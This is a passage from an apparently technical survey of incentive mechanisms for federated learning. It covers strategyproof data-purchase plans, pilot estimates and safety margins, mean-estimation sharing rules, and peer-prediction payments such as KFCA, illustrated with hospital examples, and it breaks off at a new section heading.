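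1. The payment cancels the agent's cost, so its utility is $a_k(m)-c_km_k+R_k=a_k(m)+C_k$, which is never more than $1+C_k$.
2. If agent $k$ reports truthfully, the plan meets its target, so $a_k(m)=1$ and the agent gets this maximum.

Procaccia and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is strategyproof. But the second step assumes that the other agents' reports are accurate too, because the plan may rely on their samples to meet agent $k$'s target. Suppose 10% of hospital 1's patients have a rare condition, while hospital 2 has no such patients but reports that half of its patients have the condition. If samples cost the same at both hospitals, the server orders about six samples, nearly all from hospital 2, and hospital 1 gets a model that was probably trained on no cases of the condition.

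Hospital 1 could protect itself by inventing another condition that affects 6% of its patients and none of hospital 2's. The server would then order about 50 samples from hospital 1, which would almost certainly include cases of the real condition. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, and the proof establishes only Nash incentive compatibility. An honest mistake in hospital 2's report would do the same damage as a lie.

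The yes-or-no target is also essential. Procaccia and colleagues argue that it can represent a smoother preference, because an agent that weighs accuracy against cost stops at some level of accuracy, and the target can be set to that level. But this assumes that the agent pays for its own samples. If the server reimburses these costs, an agent that values any further improvement would ask for as much data as possible, even if it knew its distribution exactly.

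### Why the server cannot easily pay less

VCG payments would require the exact cheapest plan, which may be too hard to compute. Procaccia and colleagues show that approximate plans leave little room for other payment rules. Their uniqueness theorem has three conditions:

- There are two agents.
- Payments are contribution-based, which means that an agent's report affects its payment only through the plan.
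- The algorithm that computes the plan is locally oblivious. For any two neighbouring plans, which differ by one sample, an agent can switch the outcome from one to the other by changing its report, and both plans meet everyone's targets under either report.

Under these conditions, every strategyproof payment has the form $c_km_k+C_k$, apart from a term that depends only on the other agent's report. If one of two neighbouring plans left an agent with more money after costs, the agent would report whatever led to that plan, since both meet its target. The payment minus the cost must therefore be the same for both plans. Applying this argument to successive neighbours shows that the difference is constant across any connected set of plans for which the algorithm is locally oblivious.

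Procaccia and colleagues prove that, in some learning problems, their linear program satisfies the last condition for plans in which both agents supply at least $2H\ln H$ samples, or about 391 each with 50 candidate models. The theorem does not rule out other payments for smaller plans, for every learning problem, or for federations with more than two agents.

Someone has to fund the reimbursements. The server can recover some of the money by setting $C_k$ below zero, which acts as a fixed entry fee. In the Alice and Bob example, charging each agent the cost of one sample would pay for the two-sample plan and still leave both much better off than they would be alone. But the server has to set the fee before it sees the reports, so it does not yet know how much data it will have to buy. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that making honesty a dominant strategy requires an outside budget or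 some form of cost sharing.

### When an agent misjudges its rare cases

Procaccia and colleagues assume that agents know the distributions they report. The following calculations drop that assumption and do not come from their paper.

Suppose a single hospital has two kinds of patient, the rare kind makes up 10% of its cases, and let $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. A model that has never seen the rare kind may have an error of 0.10, which is too high, so the plan has to include at least one rare case with 95% probability. The chance that $m$ samples contain none is $0.9^m$, which first falls below 0.05 at $m=29$.

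The hospital estimates the rare share from a pilot sample and reports it. The server then orders the fewest samples that would be enough if the report were correct. The table shows what happens under different reports when the true share is 0.10.

| Reported share of the rare kind | Samples the server orders | Chance that the model misses its target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 0.047 |
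| 0.06 | 49 | 0.006 |
| 0.051 | 58 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 or less | 1 | 1.00 |

If the pilot estimate is 0.20, an honest hospital gets 14 samples and fails nearly a quarter of the time. Reporting 0.06 instead gets it 49 samples, and the server pays for all of them. The hospital gains nothing from a smaller plan, so if it doubts its estimate at all, it does better to report a lower share.

The hospital can even protect itself without knowing anything about the true share, by reporting a share just above 0.05. This report leads to 59 samples, which is enough for any share above 0.05. If the true share is 0.05 or less, the hospital can ignore the rare kind and still meet its target. The report is therefore a dominant strategy, even for an agent with Knightian uncertainty. But it contains no information about the hospital's patients, so the server could have ordered 59 samples without asking. The server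 also pays for 30 more samples than the hospital needs.

The last row of the table shows the danger of reporting too low a number. The linear program includes a constraint only if some agent reports a disagreement above $\varepsilon$, so a report of 0.05 or less removes the rare kind from the plan. An honest hospital can make this mistake by chance, because the rare kind is absent from a pilot of ten patients 35% of the time. A hospital that reported its raw estimate from such a pilot would miss its target about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

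The linear program offers some protection because it requires more data than necessary. With two kinds of patient and four possible labellings, it requires 20 samples for a reported share of 0.20, which lowers the chance of failure from 23% to 12%. When only one kind of case is in doubt, the program can tolerate an overestimate of up to roughly its approximation factor, which is 1.46 here. If many kinds are rare, together they use up this margin.

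Overstating needs is less effective in a federation, because the server may assign the extra samples to another agent. If hospital 2 reports that half of its patients are of the rare kind, it is the cheapest source of them whether hospital 1 reports 0.10 or 0.06. Hospital 1 then depends on hospital 2's estimate, which it cannot check by collecting more data about its own patients.

### Adding a safety margin

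If agents will add their own margins anyway, the server could ask for honest estimates and add a margin itself. Suppose 10 of 100 pilot patients are of the rare kind. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for their share is 0.055. Planning for that share instead of the observed 0.1 raises the number of samples needed from 29 to 53.

With such a margin, the server should still keep every kind whose share could plausibly exceed $\varepsilon$ and plan for a share of at least $\varepsilon$. It must not drop a kind just because the estimate is too uncertain. If 2 of 10 pilot patients are of the rare kind, the lower limit is 0.037. This is below $\varepsilon$, so the program would drop the rare kind if the server used the lower limit alone. The rule instead gives 59 samples again.

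Planners of clinical trials face a similar problem. They often use a small pilot to estimate how much outcomes vary between patients, and a low estimate makes the main trial too small. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that uses the upper confidence limit of the variance instead of the estimate itself. By its formula, an 80% limit makes the main trial 40% larger after a pilot of 20 patients and 17% larger after a pilot of 70. A 95% limit nearly doubles the main trial after a pilot of 20.

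A margin protects agents against sampling error, but agents can still misreport strategically. If the server bases the margin on the size of the pilot, a hospital can claim a smaller pilot to get a larger margin. If the server adds the same margin for everyone, it also pays for extra data from hospitals that know their distributions well.

### Taking larger pilot samples

A larger pilot makes the report more accurate, but the pilot must be very large before raw estimates are safe to use. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilot trials, recommends 60 to 100 subjects for estimating how often an event occurs, and finds that studies planned from pilot estimates tend to be too small. In the hospital example, a pilot of 100 patients leads to a plan of fewer than 29 samples 42% of the time. About 6% of the time, the estimated rare share is 0.05 or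 less, and the plan omits the rare kind.

The savings from a pilot are also limited. Whitehead and colleagues look for the pilot size that minimises the total number of patients in the pilot and the main trial, since beyond some point a larger pilot adds more patients than it saves in the main trial. In the hospital example, a perfect estimate would save only 30 samples compared with ordering 59 in advance, so a pilot of 100 patients would cost more than it saved if each patient cost as much as a training sample.

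Pilots are more attractive if labelling is the main cost, because a hospital can estimate how often models disagree from unlabelled scans before paying a doctor to label any. But if the main concern is the privacy risk of using a patient's record at all, the pilot carries that risk too. The server would also need to verify the pilot, because otherwise a hospital could report whatever estimate got it the most data.

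The server can avoid asking about distributions by collecting samples in several rounds and using each round to decide where to sample next. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, analyse this approach for unknown distributions. When some candidate model is correct everywhere, each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. The server trains a model on samples from a weighted mixture of the agents.
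2. It tests the model on fresh samples from every agent.
3. It raises the weight of agents for whom the model does badly, and lowers the weight of the rest.

The final prediction is a majority vote among the models from all rounds. If the server must decide everything in advance, it needs on the order of $dK/\varepsilon$ samples. With four rounds, it needs about $(d\sqrt K+K)/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 agents, this makes the term that grows with $d$ about ten times smaller. About $\log K$ rounds bring the total close to the optimum of $(d+K)/\varepsilon$.

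If no candidate is perfect, the algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt K$ rounds to get close to the best possible sample size. Each round delays training, because the server must wait for one set of samples before ordering the next.

Haghtalab and colleagues treat the distributions as sources that the server can sample from, not as agents with interests. Sampling in rounds means that a hospital doesn't have to report its distribution, which it may be unable to do accurately, but the hospital could still falsify its data. Returning wrong labels, for example, would make the model appear to do badly on its patients and could lead the server to draw more samples from it.

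### Making agents share the cost

An agent would be more careful about asking for unnecessary data if it had to pay for some of it. Regulators of monopolies face the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) explains in *Jean Tirole* that a regulator who compensates a firm for higher costs leaves it with no real motive to keep them low. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator combines a lump sum with a payment that covers part of the firm's costs. The regulator does not know how efficient the firm is, but it has to know how likely different levels of efficiency are to choose the right combination.

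Suppose a hospital considers rare shares of 0.10 and 0.20 equally likely, each sample costs 0.01, and meeting the target is worth 1. With full reimbursement, the hospital is equally happy with 29 samples or 59. If it pays 10% of the cost, it still wants to go from 14 samples to 29, because the extra 15 cost it 0.015 and raise its chance of having an adequate plan from 0.5 to 1. Another 30 samples would cost it 0.03 and bring no benefit. Paying a small part of the cost is therefore enough to stop the hospital from asking for more than 29.

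But partial reimbursement gives agents who know their distributions a reason to lie. When the true share is 0.10, the linear program requires 42 samples, although 29 would be enough. A hospital that pays any part of the cost can report a share of 0.141, get a plan with 29 samples, and still meet its target. By the uniqueness theorem, only full reimbursement can prevent this kind of misreport.

It also brings back free-riding. Suppose two hospitals have the same costs and a rare share of 0.10 each. If one falsely reports 0.09, the other appears to be a slightly better source of rare cases, so the program assigns it all the samples needed for the rare kind. With full reimbursement, neither hospital would care who supplied the data.

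VCG payments would handle both problems better in principle. They align each agent's interest with the group's, so an unsure hospital would ask for extra samples only if their benefit to the group exceeded their cost. But the server would have to find the exact optimum, and the hospital would need probabilities for its possible distributions to decide what to ask for.

### Paying for accuracy instead of samples

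The server could also pay for the accuracy of the result and let the agent decide how much data to use. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client who hires a provider to train a model and cannot see how many samples the provider used. Under certain conditions on how accuracy improves with data, the best contract pays the whole budget if the model reaches an accuracy threshold on a separate test set, and nothing otherwise. The provider pays for its own samples, so it has no reason to buy more than it needs to earn the payment.

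To set the threshold, the client has to predict how accuracy depends on the number of samples. In experiments on MNIST, Saig and colleagues did this by extrapolating from a small pilot dataset. When the client underestimated the accuracy that a given amount of data would produce, the final model became gradually worse as the error grew. But even a slight overestimate made accuracy collapse, because the provider could not expect to reach the threshold and so used the smallest dataset available. A client who is unsure should therefore set the threshold on the low side.

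Applying this to a federation would require test cases from each agent's local distribution, and usually only the agent can supply them. A hospital could choose easy cases to collect the payment. Accuracy on its patients also depends on other hospitals' data, so the hospital could lose the payment because of another hospital's bad estimate. Neither problem arises in Saig and colleagues' setting, because the client tests the model on independent cases and the provider controls all the training data.

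## Judging an agent's data by comparing it with other agents' data

A server can compare the records or model updates that agents submit, without asking them to describe their distributions. If ten hospitals treat similar patients and nine submit honest records, invented records from the tenth will probably look different. The server can then penalize the tenth hospital for the difference, even though nobody knows the true distribution. But records from a hospital with unusual patients will also look different, even if they are all genuine.

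### Sharing records to estimate a common mean

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies agents who all want to estimate the mean of the same normal distribution and have no prior for it. An agent's penalty is the cost of the records it collects plus its expected squared error at the value of the mean that makes this error largest. No money changes hands, so the server can reward an agent only by returning better data.

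Suppose 25 hospitals want to estimate the average length of stay, stays have a standard deviation of 10 days, and each record costs 0.01 to collect. Each hospital wants to minimize its penalty, which is its mean squared error plus its collection cost. A hospital working alone does best with 100 records, which give it an error of 1 and a cost of 1. If all 25 collect 20 records each and share them, each has an error of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2, for a penalty of 0.4. But a hospital that collects nothing and uses the other 480 records has a penalty of only 0.21. Under simple pooling, the hospitals therefore collect only 100 records in total in equilibrium, and their penalties add up to 26 instead of 10.

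The server could share the pool only with hospitals that submit at least 20 records, but a hospital could invent 20. Chen and colleagues' mechanism checks the content of a submission instead of its size. In a federation of more than four agents, the server does the following for each hospital:

1. It picks 20 of the other hospitals' records at random and returns them unchanged.
2. It computes the difference between the average of these 20 records and the average of the hospital's own submission.
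3. It adds random noise to each of the other 460 records. The variance of the noise is the squared difference multiplied by a constant, which is about 28 in this example.
4. It returns the noisy records and tells the hospital the variance of the noise.

The hospital then averages all the records it has, giving less weight to the noisy ones. The table shows the results that Chen and colleagues' formulas give when the other hospitals are honest.

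| What the hospital does | Error | Collection cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone with 100 records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Collects 20 records and submits them | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Collects 5 records and submits them | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Collects nothing and invents its records | up to 5.00 | 0 | up to 5.00 |

A hospital that invents records does not know how far they are from the true mean. In the worst case, the noise makes the 460 records worthless and leaves the hospital with only 20 clean ones. Generating more records from a few real ones does not help either. The average of 5 real records has an error variance of 20, while the average of 20 records simulated from them has one of about 25.

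Chen and colleagues prove that collecting the recommended number of records and submitting them unchanged is a Nash equilibrium. Every agent does at least as well as it would alone, and the total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible total (1.85 times in this example). The penalty is above the minimum because honest hospitals' averages differ by chance, so they receive noisy data too.

The server also has to recommend the best way to combine the records. If it set the noise assuming that hospitals would use a simple average, a hospital with a better method could collect fewer records and still get an acceptable estimate.

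The total penalty can be lower when agents have fewer options. If they cannot falsify records, the server can share the pool with everyone who submits enough, and the total penalty reaches its minimum. If they must use the server's estimate, as when a federated server installs a model directly on a phone, the total can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes. But the second mechanism is no longer truthful if agents can combine what they receive with their own data.

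The guarantee holds for every possible mean, so it suits agents who do not know their distribution, but it requires them all to have the same one. Suppose one hospital's patients stay 5 days longer on average. Its honest submission raises the average noise variance to 3.5 times that of a typical hospital. The records it receives also come from patients with shorter average stays, so following the recommended method would give it a squared error above 6, which is worse than it would get using only its own data. Chen and colleagues extend their mechanism to non-normal data with many dimensions, where honesty is approximately optimal, but the agents must still share one distribution.

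#### Agents with different sampling costs

In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025), every agent wants to know the means of several normal distributions, but agents differ in which data they can collect cheaply. For example, a children's hospital might trade data on children for data on adults. With $K$ agents, the total penalty in the paper's equilibrium is at most on the order of $\sqrt K$ times the minimum, and under favourable conditions it is within a constant factor of the minimum.

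They also prove that no nontrivial mechanism can avoid the factor of $\sqrt K$ in the worst case, make honesty a dominant strategy, or guarantee that agents benefit from joining whatever the others do. When a mechanism compares submissions, honesty is not a dominant strategy because an honest hospital is the one that looks different if the others submit false data.

In this setting, the server need not treat unusual data as suspicious, because it can compare records on children with other records on children. A federation of hospitals could use the same approach if the hospitals differed only in their mix of patients, but it would not help if similar children had different outcomes at different hospitals.

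### The Cramér–von Mises mechanism

Comparing averages misses many kinds of fabrication, since invented data can have the right mean and the wrong shape. The Cramér–von Mises test compares whole distributions. Let $F_X(t)$ be the share of values in dataset $X$ that are at most $t$. For datasets of sizes $n$ and $m$, the statistic is

$$\frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}\sum_{z}\big(F_X(z)-F_Y(z)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all $n+m$ values in both datasets. For $X=\{1,3\}$ and $Y=\{2,4\}$, the two shares differ by 0.5 at the values 1 and 3 and agree at 2 and 4, so the statistic is 0.125.

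Charging agents based on this statistic would not make them honest. Suppose 8 of a hospital's 10 patients were not readmitted, and its prior carries the weight of two earlier patients with each outcome. Its best estimate of the share not readmitted at other hospitals is 10/14, or about 0.71. If the server penalises the distance between the hospital's data and the others', the hospital can expect a smaller penalty if it changes one outcome and reports 0.7 instead of the true 0.8.

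Clinton and colleagues, in their work on truthful data sharing, remove this incentive by having the server make the best guess for the agent. In the Bayesian version, the server takes these steps for each agent:

1. It draws one value $T$ at random from the other agents' data and calls the rest $Z$.
2. It treats the agent's submission as genuine and uses the prior to predict $F_Z(T)$, the share of $Z$ that is at most $T$.
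3. It charges the agent the squared difference between this prediction and the actual share.

The average of the updated beliefs is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. The server computes this average if the agent submits its true data, so no other submission can lower the agent's expected loss when the other agents are honest.

If $T$ is a patient who was not readmitted, the server's prediction for the hospital above is 11/15, or 0.73, since $T$ itself counts as evidence. If the hospital copies each of its records ten times, the prediction becomes 0.79. When the other hospitals have very many records, the copying raises the expected loss from 0.0122 to 0.0155, because the server gives ten patients too much weight. If $T$ is a readmitted patient, the loss is zero in either case.

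Genuine extra records do reduce the loss. Clinton and colleagues call this property "more is better" and prove it for any prior under which another record is always informative. If everyone is honest, the expected loss is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac1{n_k}+\frac1{|Z|}\right).$$

With 10,000 records in $Z$, increasing a hospital's own records from 100 to 400 lowers the bound from about 0.0025 to 0.00065. For images and text, the server converts each record into several numerical features, then averages the losses over them.

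The prior-free version replaces the Bayesian prediction with a simpler calculation. Honesty is then only approximately optimal, but the most an agent can gain by being dishonest approaches zero as agents submit more data. In experiments, Clinton and colleagues had agents pad their datasets with records from simple fitted models, image generators and language models. These submissions led to larger losses than honest ones. The experiments also showed that earlier mechanisms based on comparing means work poorly on data that are not normally distributed.

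### When honest data look false

The proof of truthfulness fails for an agent whose distribution differs from the others'. Suppose the readmission rate is 20% at one hospital and 25% elsewhere. As that hospital submits more honest records, the server's prediction of the rate elsewhere approaches 20%, so the squared error approaches 0.0025. A typical hospital with only 75 records would have the same error on average, if the prior has little influence. If the unusual hospital's rate were 10%, its error would be about the same as that of a typical hospital with eight records.

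Such a hospital also has a reason to lie. If it knows the national rate and has 1,000 records with 200 readmissions, it can change 50 outcomes and look typical. Clinton and colleagues' results do not rule this out.

No statistic computed only from submissions can distinguish an honest agent with unusual data from a dishonest agent who submits the same data. A hospital that submits data with a 20% readmission rate may have unusual patients, or it may have typical patients and invented records. If the submissions are identical in both cases, a payment that depends only on submissions must be identical too. A rule that protects the honest hospital therefore also protects the dishonest one, and more data from other hospitals does not help tell them apart. The server needs an additional assumption about how honest agents' data are related, or outside evidence.

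### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays an agent according to how its report compares with other agents' reports, and it does not need a known correct answer. The agents do not need identical data, but their reports must be correlated. Suppose two hospitals use models to label scans as "tumour" or "clear", half the scans show a tumour, and each model is right 90% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the two labels match on 82% of scans.

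Paying for agreement alone would reward a hospital for always reporting "clear", which requires no work. The server therefore compares reports on the same scan and then subtracts a comparison of reports on two different scans. If $S$ is the score for a pair of reports, the server pays

$$S(r_1,r_2)-S(r_1',r_2'),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ refer to the same scan and $r_1'$ and $r_2'$ to different ones. If matching reports score 1 and others 0, honest hospitals earn $0.82-0.50=0.32$ per scan on average. A hospital that always reports "clear" earns nothing.

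The general form uses a delta matrix, which measures how much more often two signals occur together than they would by chance:

$$\Delta(a,b)=\Pr(Z_1=a,\,Z_2=b)-\Pr(Z_1=a)\Pr(Z_2=b).$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the labels that the two hospitals' models produce. Both labels are "tumour" on 41% of scans, against 25% by chance, so the entry for two "tumour" labels is 0.16. The entry for two "clear" labels is also 0.16, and the entries for mismatched labels are −0.16.

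#### Correlated Agreement and label flipping

Correlated Agreement (CA) scores a pair of reports as 1 if the pair's entry in the delta matrix is positive and as 0 otherwise, so it can reward reports that are related but not equal. But if the server estimates the matrix from the reports themselves, a hospital can reverse every label without losing money. Its reports then disagree with the honest hospital's 82% of the time, so the estimated entries for disagreeing pairs become positive and CA rewards those pairs.

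*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* proposes a simpler rule, KFCA, under which only matching reports score 1. The server does not have to estimate the matrix, and the flipper loses money.

| Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Average payment to each under CA | Average payment to each under KFCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Honest | Reverses every label | 0.32 | −0.32 |
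| Honest | Always reports "clear" | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every label | Reverses every label | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The result in the second row depends on how the server obtains the matrix. If the server knew the correct matrix in advance, or estimated one matrix from many mostly honest pairs, CA would also punish a lone flipper.

KFCA relies on what the paper calls the categorical-world condition: equal signals must occur together more often than by chance, and every pair of different signals less often. The argument for honesty is then short:

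1. The expected payment is the sum of $\Delta(a,b)$ over all pairs of signals that lead to matching reports.
2. Honest reports include every diagonal entry, which is positive, and exclude every other entry, which is negative.
3. Any other pair of strategies loses a positive entry or adds a negative one, unless both agents relabel their signals in the same way.

If the other agent is honest, each diagonal entry only needs to be the largest in its row. The full condition also rules out gains from joint deviations. For example, if two hospitals often confused "mild" with "moderate", the entries for these mismatches could be positive, and both hospitals could earn more by merging the two labels.

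#### The honest majority

The exception in step 3 is the last row of the table. If every hospital calls tumours "clear" and clear scans "tumour", their reports match just as well as honest ones. No mechanism that sees only reports can detect this. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* therefore assumes an honest majority. If a fraction $\lambda$ of agents adopt the same relabelling, an honest agent earns more than one of them by

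$$(1-2\lambda)(D+O),$$

where $D$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $O$ is the size of the negative entries that the relabelling selects. In the scan example, $D$ and $O$ are both 0.32. If 20% of the hospitals flip their labels, honest hospitals earn 0.19 and flippers lose 0.19. At 50% the difference vanishes, and above 50% flipping pays better.

Honesty is therefore optimal only for an agent who expects most others to be honest. The 50% limit in the two-label case also assumes that the labels are equally common and the errors are symmetric. With more labels, the limit depends on which labels honest and dishonest agents confuse.

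### Agreement on model updates

Federations often have no public set of scans to label. In that case, KFCA treats each model parameter as a task. An agent's report is the sign of the change its local training made to that parameter, and the assumed correct answer is the direction that would improve the shared model.

Atypical agents have an incentive to exaggerate their updates, and this version cannot deter them. Multiplying an update by ten changes none of its signs, so the payment stays the same. The server would need another rule to limit the size of updates.

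An honest atypical agent also earns less. With two equally common signs and symmetric, independent errors, agents with error rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ earn on average

$$\tfrac12(1-2\alpha_1)(1-2\alpha_2).$$

Two agents that are each wrong on 10% of parameters earn 0.32 each. If one of them is wrong on 30% instead, the payment falls to 0.16. A hospital's "error" may be the correct direction for its own patients. A hospital that is wrong on 50% of parameters earns nothing, and above 50% it would earn more by sending random signs.

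#### The reply about non-i.i.d. data

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* distinguishes between agents having non-i.i.d. data and the categorical-world condition, which concerns the signs of correlations after training. It argues that differences in agents' data make the signals noisier but rarely make them wrong more than half the time, because all agents start from the same model and minimise the same loss.

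The evidence partly supports this. The paper tested five levels of skew, dividing MNIST among five agents at each level. The condition held for all ten pairs of agents at every level. At the most extreme level, honest agents earned 0.039 and an agent that deviated earned −0.039. By the formula above, a payment of 0.039 corresponds to agents choosing the right sign for about 64% of parameters. For AG News, a collection of news articles, the paper reports that the condition held for every pair at every level of skew except the most extreme, for which it gives no result.

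However, agents with different data do not minimise the same loss. At the best shared model, their weighted gradients cancel out, so they cannot all point the same way. In the earlier example with four quadratic losses, the gradients at the shared optimum are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5, so agent 3 has the opposite sign to everyone else even though it is honest. If this pattern held for every parameter, with positive and negative signs equally common for each agent, agent 3 would earn −0.5 and the others about 0.17. KFCA would treat agent 3 exactly like an agent that reverses its signs. A test early in training could miss this problem, because most changes to the model help every agent at that stage.

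The paper also acknowledges that the payment depends on overlap between agents' data. If one agent has only cases of kind A and another only cases of kind B, each model predicts a single label almost every time, so their predictions are not correlated and the agents are not paid. The paper calls this the correct behaviour, because agents with no overlapping knowledge cannot validate each other. That is true of any peer prediction without outside evidence, but it means that an honest agent can work hard and earn nothing.

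#### Language-model adapters and circuit boards

KFCA is more practical than CA in large federations. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of agents if the server compares each agent with a fixed number of peers, while CA's grows with the square of that number because it re-estimates the matrix for all pairs.

The paper tested KFCA on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in general language, finance, medicine and programming. Agents trained only adapters, small sets of additional parameters, and sent those to the server. The condition held in all four fields and all ten rounds. Honest agents earned between about 0.21 and 0.45, while agents that reversed their signs earned between −0.46 and −0.37. Random or all-zero updates earned nothing. An agent that sent an old update instead of training again earned less the older it was.

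These results show that KFCA can detect laziness and sabotage, but the agents had i.i.d. data in equal amounts. No agent was atypical, so the tests do not show whether honest atypical agents would be safe.

A test on circuit-board inspection used 672 images from five sites. One site had low-quality data and earned less than the other four, which earned similar amounts. Paying a site less is useful if its data are poor, but the server could not tell from the payment alone whether the site had bad images or made a different kind of board.

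### A separate matrix for each pair of agents

An atypical agent may differ from others in a consistent way, so its updates can still help predict theirs. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* to score agents without test data. They round each parameter change to one of several levels and estimate a separate delta matrix for every pair they compare. They estimate each matrix on half of the parameters and score the other half, so that an agent cannot earn points for a rare report just because that report was used to estimate the matrix.

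In the example with four quadratic losses, this method would pay agent 3, which KFCA punishes. Agent 3 always has the opposite sign to the others, and the pairwise matrix would record this as a perfect correlation. Agent 3 would therefore earn 0.5, just as the other agents would from each other. Unfortunately, an agent that deliberately reversed its signs, which KFCA also punishes, would earn 0.5 too.

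The formal guarantee is that, with high probability, honest reporting earns strictly more than sending updates that contain no information, and at most $\varepsilon$ less than any distortion that preserves some information. The guarantee therefore allows such a distortion to earn as much as honest reporting, or up to $\varepsilon$ more.

This guarantee needs on the order of $9h^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ parameters, where $h$ is the number of levels and $\delta$ the chance of failure. With eight levels, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a hidden constant of one, that is about 173,000, while the network Lv and colleagues tested had 159,010. They also assume that changes to different parameters are independent and follow the same distribution. They support this with two statistical tests that found no significant difference or correlation between two randomly chosen parameters, which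 is weak evidence about an entire network.

Lv and colleagues ran experiments with agents whose data differed widely. They sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks, and gave two blocks to each of 100 agents, so most agents saw only a few digits. Twenty agents took part in each round, and the server used the scores to set their weights. When up to 20% of agents sent random updates, the server gave those agents almost no weight, compared with 5% each under FedAvg. When no agents misbehaved, accuracy after 100 rounds was 94.21%, slightly below FedAvg's 94.58%.

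On a month of shopping data from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, the method also detected random updates when up to 30% of agents sent them. When all agents were honest, it predicted better than FedAvg. Lv and colleagues suggest that real users have many uninformative records, so data quantity is a poor measure of value. The tests covered random updates and added noise, but not sign-reversed or exaggerated updates.

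### Paying agents to become more typical

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, treat atypical data as something that agents should correct. Let $\delta_k$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between agent $k$'s label shares and those of a reference distribution. Pang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference in loss between the models of agent $k$ and a randomly chosen peer $j$. The server pays agent $k$

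$$f\!\left(\frac{Q}{\Phi\delta_k^2+\Phi\delta_j^2+\Upsilon}\right),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function, $Q$ sets the scale of payments, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ are constants from the bound. An agent raises its payment by collecting cases of the labels it lacks.

Suppose $\Phi$ is 1.5 times $\Upsilon$ and the peer has $\delta_j=0.1$. Raising $\delta_k$ from 0.1 to 0.9 then cuts the quantity inside $f$ by more than half. A phone user could perhaps add more varied photographs, but a children's hospital cannot easily add data from adults. Even if it could, it would pay to collect cases that matter little to its own patients.

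The mechanism allows agents' data distributions to differ, but the server must know the reference distribution and have validation data from it. Pang and colleagues argue that publishing the reference distribution gives agents a target. This avoids the problem of not knowing the distribution, but someone must then choose one for everybody.

They also prove that an equilibrium exists in which no agent gains by changing its effort, provided that one agent's effort does not affect the others too strongly. In experiments on four image datasets, an agent earned more at the calculated effort level than at the others they tried. Both results concern effort, so they do not show that an agent would lose by sending a false model. In *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling*, Zhao, Gong and Mao pay agents according to the final model's loss on a single labelled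 test case instead of comparing agents with each other, so the server has to choose whose cases to test.

### Learning how agents' reports are related

A server that uses the same agents many times can learn how their reports are related and adjust its payments. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies this for labelling tasks in general, not specifically for federated learning. At the start, the server knows neither how accurate the agents are nor how common each label is.

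"Paying Strategic Contributors in Federated Learning When They Do Not Know Their Own Data Distributions" gives an example in which two agents label pictures of cats and tigers with 90% accuracy, and studying a picture costs an agent 0.1. If the server pays 1 for agreement and charges 1 for disagreement, an honest agent earns an average of 0.64 per picture. Reducing both amounts to 5/32 lowers the average payment to 0.1, the least that covers the agent's cost.

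But if the agents are only 80% accurate, the cheap rule pays 0.056 and they have no reason to do the work. The rule with payments of 1 still works as long as both agents are equally accurate and right at least 66% of the time. A server that is unsure of the agents' accuracy can therefore protect itself by paying more than the minimum.

Han and colleagues reduce this extra payment over time:

1. In a warm-up phase, the server obtains the true labels from an outside expert and pays agents for matching them.
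2. It uses the reports to estimate how each agent's labels are related to those of one other agent.
3. It chooses payments that keep honesty optimal for every relationship close enough to the estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 after longer and longer periods, reducing the safety margin as the estimate improves.

Honesty is optimal for every agent in every round, with a probability the server can choose in advance. With $N$ agents and $T$ tasks, the total overpayment grows roughly as $N\sqrt T$, and Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with such a guarantee can do substantially better. The proof assumes that agents care only about the current round, so it does not cover an agent that lies now to influence its later payments.

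In 1,000 simulated runs with three agents and a million tasks each, honesty was always the best strategy. However, the warm-up phase needed true labels for about 100,000 tasks, and each label cost ten times as much as an agent's own work.

The agents do not have to be equally accurate or make the same errors, because the server learns a separate relationship for each pair it compares. The true labels also provide the outside evidence needed to tell an unusual agent from one that reverses its labels. The comparison works if each agent's relationship with its peer stays stable and the agent's labels are informative about the peer's. The warm-up phase also requires agents to be right more often than wrong by a sufficient margin.

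A federation could follow this approach by having doctors label a public set of scans. The approach would be much harder to apply to gradients, because an expert who can tell whether a scan shows a tumour cannot tell which gradient an honest hospital with unusual patients should have sent.

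## Whether agents join, and who gains, when their data differ

Even if every hospital reports honestly, each still decides whether to join the federation and how much data to contribute. Its decision depends on how the federation divides the gains from sharing. The server can divide them through payments, the quality of the model each hospital receives, or the weight it gives each hospital's data.

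### Free-riding and unequal models

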